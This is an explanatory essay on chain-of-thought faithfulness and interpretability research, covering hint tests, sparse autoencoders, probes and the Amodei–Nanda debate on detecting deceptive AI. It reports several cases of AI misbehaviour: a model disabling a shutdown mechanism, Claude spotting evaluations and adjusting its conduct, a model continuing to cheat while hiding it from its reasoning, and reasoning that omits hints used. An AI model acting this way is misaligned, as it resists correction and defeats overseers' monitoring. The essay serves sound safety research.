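Researchers usually test faithfulness without looking inside the model. They plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes one such study, in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the models frequently didn't mention the hints in their reasoning.

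Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat these texts as reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base part of their case on models they trained to solve mazes. The training data included the steps of a standard search algorithm for each maze. When the team swapped the steps between mazes, so that they described the wrong maze, the models did as well or better. Accuracy dipped only when the data mixed correct and swapped steps. This shows that a model can benefit from intermediate text that makes no sense as reasoning, but not that such text is meaningless in a large model trained on ordinary language. The team also found that people who saw a model's reasoning were more likely to accept its wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

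Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports further reasons for doubt, including a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answer. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some earlier criticism by Apple researchers as the result of a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Outsiders can't easily resolve these doubts for the leading models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw chains of thought.

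In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test itself. They argue that a chain of thought, being a summary, can leave something out without being false. In their experiments, the hint test classed at least 80% of chains as unfaithful. Many of the same chains counted as faithful under other tests, which check whether the chain or its steps affect the answer. For some models, more than half did.

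Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. When given a hint from a supposed Stanford professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But a user normally sees only one attempt, and a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach 89% over 16 independent attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in the formatting.

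The results are easier to reconcile if faithfulness depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach its answer. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models from six families. All of them followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. When using a hint required a calculation that a model could not easily do without writing it out, most models rarely followed the hint without revealing this in their reasoning. The pattern varied by model and task, but it fits the cosine case, where the user had already supplied an answer and Haiku didn't need its working to reach it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work on the reverse problem, "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

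*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model reached it by the steps it gave.

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that hold across many prompts. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) took up a similar idea, comparing what a model writes with evidence from its internal computation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the Jacobian lens to follow two open models as they wrote, and trained a simple classifier on the results. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on faithful and unfaithful chains of thought, was about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. An LLM that judged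 the written reasoning alone did much worse. With an error rate of about one in four, the classifier can pick out chains that deserve a closer look, but it isn't reliable enough to confirm that any single chain is faithful.

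## Whether AI must be understood before it can be trusted

Anthropic studies the inside of its models partly to find out whether people can safely rely on them. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of April 2025, gives the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Training produces a model's inner workings, so developers cannot fully predict what it will do.
2. Training might produce a model that deceives people or seeks power.
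3. Such a model could behave well in tests, so good results do not rule out the danger.
4. Researchers who could look inside the model would have a good chance of finding the problem.
5. People therefore need a reliable way to look inside very powerful models before depending on them.

In the essay, Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work, but he does not demand complete understanding. He adds that every advance in interpretability makes problems easier to find. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated information sheet, makes the case more briefly and suggests that interpretability tools could one day warn people when a model is being deceptive. None of the independent accounts of The Economist's articles attributes this argument to the newspaper, so the available record supports attributing it only to Anthropic.

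Hardly anyone disputes that training produces a model's inner workings, but when Amodei wrote his essay it was less clear that training would produce a deceptive model. He conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions, only experiments that had guided the training somewhat artificially. But his argument requires only that deception be a real possibility, because relying on a deceptive model could do great harm.

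### What tests of behaviour can show

Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody would rely on them. A study by Apollo Research, which Neel Nanda, the leader of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, gives some evidence for this worry. During tests for scheming, Claude sometimes said it might be under evaluation, and once it guessed exactly what the testers wanted to see. Sometimes it then behaved accordingly.

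Testers can also change a model's instructions and see whether its behaviour changes. Palisade Research gave a model ten easy maths questions and told it partway through that it would be shut down after the next one. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. Nanda's colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the questions, though its behaviour had looked like an instinct for self-preservation. When the team told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. The team found the cause by changing the prompt, without examining the model's activations.

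That worked because the model wrote down what it was doing, and a model that was hiding something might not. Nanda suggests setting traps for such models, or questioning many copies that cannot coordinate their answers. Researchers can also use a model's internals to improve the tests. Nanda's talk in December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises a test. In that work, simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations, was more effective than complex methods. Amodei is right that good behaviour can mislead, but better tests may help with this as much as better explanations of how the model works.

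### What a look inside can miss

Nanda used to accept Amodei's argument, but criticised it in May 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He wrote that people who make the argument reject behavioural tests as unreliable without holding interpretability to the same standard. To show that a model has no deceptive mechanism, researchers would have to know that they had not overlooked one, and any part of the model they do not understand could contain one.

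Sparse autoencoders may miss many of a model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading types on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for a similar share of the variation in the model's activations. They did not necessarily miss as many features, since real activations may differ from the artificial data, but the share of variation explained is clearly no guide to how many features an autoencoder has found.

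A feature for lying may be active when a model reads about a lie, so finding that feature active does not show that the model itself is lying. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) accept that it may be hard to separate features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it, but argue that a detector that flags both would still help to catch the dangerous mechanisms. This is a good argument if somebody has time to check the false alarms.

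Checking such a detector is harder still. When a model states a falsehood, researchers often cannot tell whether it is lying, making an honest mistake or following a rule of thumb. One solution is to plant a fault, as researchers at Anthropic did when they trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and a team using a sparse autoencoder won. Nanda says the team's member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. This is good evidence that the tool can help people find a planted goal. But the teams knew there was something to find, whereas auditors of a real model would not know when to stop looking.

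A detector may also stop working if developers train a model to satisfy it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model not to mention cheating in its written chain of thought, and it went on cheating without mentioning it. Nanda sees the same risk for detectors that read activations. Without such training, Nanda thinks these detectors should be hard to evade, because models get little feedback on whether they have succeeded. Developers who want to rely on a detector therefore have a strong reason not to use it in training.

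### How much understanding each aim needs

Whether AI must be understood depends on the purpose. Sharkey and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers including several from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, point out that some aims require explaining the whole model and others only a small part of it.

The most demanding aim is a mathematical proof that a model will behave in a certain way on every input in some range. Engineers sometimes prove such things about safety-critical software. According to the review, current methods are far from being able to do this for a large general-purpose model. Researchers had proved limits on the accuracy of a one-layer model trained on an artificial task, and even that was very difficult. An AI system that acts in the world presents a further problem, because the proof would also have to describe that world.

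A less demanding aim is to list all of a model's components and check that none relates to dangerous subjects such as biological weapons. This would not require explaining each component in depth, but the list would have to be complete, and the dictionaries for Sonnet were far from complete.

Looking for one specific fault requires much less understanding. A shallow description of the components that are active in the situations that cause concern may be enough. Sharkey and colleagues thought such checks were probably feasible in 2025. They also admitted that the field had produced few tools that made leading models safer in practice, though that has begun to change, mainly because of a method that explains very little.

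### Finding one fault with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether a particular thing is present. To build one, researchers collect examples with and without that thing, record the model's activations on them and train a set of weights to separate the two groups. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Its predictions are based on correlation, so the model may not use those activations to produce its answer.

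Nanda calls probes "a really simple, really boring technique" that works. The podcast's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked about an experiment in which probes had detected harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time. Nanda explained that this would impress people more than it should, because the harmful intentions were the user's.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the experiment on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They trained a probe on 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, to harmful prompts. They also turned some harmful prompts into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the text. They tested the probe on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random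 harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 0.999.

That score is excellent, but it isn't the share of harmful prompts the probe would catch, which depends on where the developer sets the alarm threshold. The score is roughly consistent with a threshold that catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 100 prompts in a million are harmful, a probe with that threshold would catch 99 of them and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

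Sparse autoencoders did worse. The best single feature could not separate the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did less well on the new prompts. The autoencoder did help expose a flaw in the data. Only the harmless prompts had included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected this before the final comparison. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. After results like these, Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains the decision, recommends starting with the simplest methods and adding complexity only if they fail.

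Google has since put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over all the tokens can fail this way. Suppose ten harmful tokens score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 20 tokens the average is 2, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is −0.94, and the probe misses the attack. The paper's new designs look for the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text, so harmless padding cannot dilute the harmful part.

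The best probes did about as well as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to read every prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts that were hardest for the probe to classify reduced errors further, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. But the new methods did little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

This is a useful application of interpretability research in a commercial product. But it doesn't address Amodei's main worry, because a probe for harmful requests doesn't detect the model's own aims. A probe for deception would need reliable examples of a model deceiving someone. Nanda gives the hypothetical case of a dataset in which 30% of the supposed deceptions are honest mistakes.

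### Having enough evidence to rely on a model

People rely on many things they do not understand, including each other. Nanda compares a guarantee that a neural network will never deceive anyone to a guarantee that a particular person will never betray you. No method could provide either. The alternative is to combine several imperfect methods and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the job. Occasionally the job requires an explanation. Amodei mentions mortgage decisions, which the law can require a lender to explain however accurate the model is.

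The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they fail on the same models. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 out of 100 deceptive models and an internal check catches 60. If their failures are independent, 8 models get past both (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). If the internal check misses every model that the tests miss, 20 get past both and the check adds nothing. Nanda's case for interpretability depends on the hope that its failures will be at least partly independent of other methods' failures.

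The example also shows why Nanda doubts that anyone will reach high reliability, which Nanda tentatively defines as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. To let through fewer than one deceptive model in 1,000, developers would need the behavioural tests and six independent internal checks, but six methods that all read the same activations are unlikely to be independent. For AI far more capable than people, Nanda sees three options: not building it, hoping that earlier AI systems find better safeguards, or using it without reliable safeguards.

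Amodei was more hopeful, and would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. Nanda could still be right if Anthropic reached that goal, because "most" can mean far less than 99.9%. Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the title of Nanda's reply suggests. Nanda had set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, then noticed that Amodei's essay did not quite make that claim.

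Other researchers think Nanda has given up on full explanations too soon. Some expect the unexplained part of a model to shrink until it hardly matters. Others doubt this but think aiming for a full explanation is the best way to produce useful tools, since sparse autoencoders came from that kind of work. Nanda finds the second view reasonable and calls the choice a matter of judgement.

People also disagree about whether internal evidence would persuade anyone. Amodei thinks the debate about deceptive AI has become polarised partly because researchers cannot catch a model "red-handed" in a deceitful thought. One reader who replied to Nanda's post doubted that anything short of bad behaviour would convince other people. If that reader is right, a company that found a worrying pattern inside its model might still have to show what the model did because of it.

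### When the company that sells a model explains it

The confusion over the 99.9% figure shows how easily the meaning of such research changes in conversation. A careful description of the result would be that a classifier could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. It is natural to describe this as "the model knew that the request was harmful", and then easy to conclude that the model had harmful intentions of its own.

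Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, advises researchers on talking to the news media about language technology. This is difficult partly because the field has long used everyday words in its own way. "Learn", as in machine learning, goes back to a 1959 paper about programs that played checkers. A person who hallucinates is presumably thinking, but researchers disagree about whether a language model that "hallucinates" is. Wilson recommends replacing such words with plainer ones where those will do, and otherwise explaining them in context. Wilson also advises researchers to tolerate ordinary metaphor and acknowledge that it is natural before explaining what the technology can't do. The advice is sensible, but Wilson did not test whether it improves public understanding and does not assess The Economist's articles.

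The argument about trust also depends on what "deceive" means. A probe might be able to detect deception if the word means only that a model gives a false answer while its activations indicate the true one. The same probe result is much weaker evidence that the model is trying to mislead someone. A report that moves from the first meaning to the second makes the finding sound more alarming, and the detector more powerful, than the experiment justifies.

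Companies have reasons to encourage the more impressive reading of their research. Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, notes that an Anthropic post about emotion concepts in Claude has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller mainly argues that almost every major interpretability result comes with two claims, that researchers have found a certain mechanism and that the model is therefore governable and the company that found the mechanism deserves trust. Evidence for the first claim is often presented as if it also supported the second. Moller thinks the bias comes from what companies emphasize and which questions they choose, and that outsiders can't easily correct it because they lack access to the models. Moller does not accuse the companies of inventing results or want readers to dismiss their research.

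Anthropic is quite open about its commercial interest. In its information sheet, it tells business customers that interpretability could give them more control over AI and an audit trail to show regulators. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" over competitors. He also argues for restricting chip exports to China, partly to give interpretability research more time. The restrictions would hold back some of those competitors too.

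Exaggeration can also affect policy. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues, whose review lists dozens of unsolved problems, call this claim false and describe it as lobbying against regulation. They warn that companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest.

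Moller does not measure how far these interests distort the research, and some published findings are evidence against a simple version of the charge. Google DeepMind's researchers published the poor results of a method in which they had invested heavily, and Kramár and colleagues reported that their probes did little against determined attackers. But admitting that a research method has failed harms a company less than admitting that its product is unsafe. Outsiders can also check some results more easily than others. Google has released Gemma 2, so anyone with enough computing power can train a probe on it, but only Google can repeat the tests on Gemini's activations.
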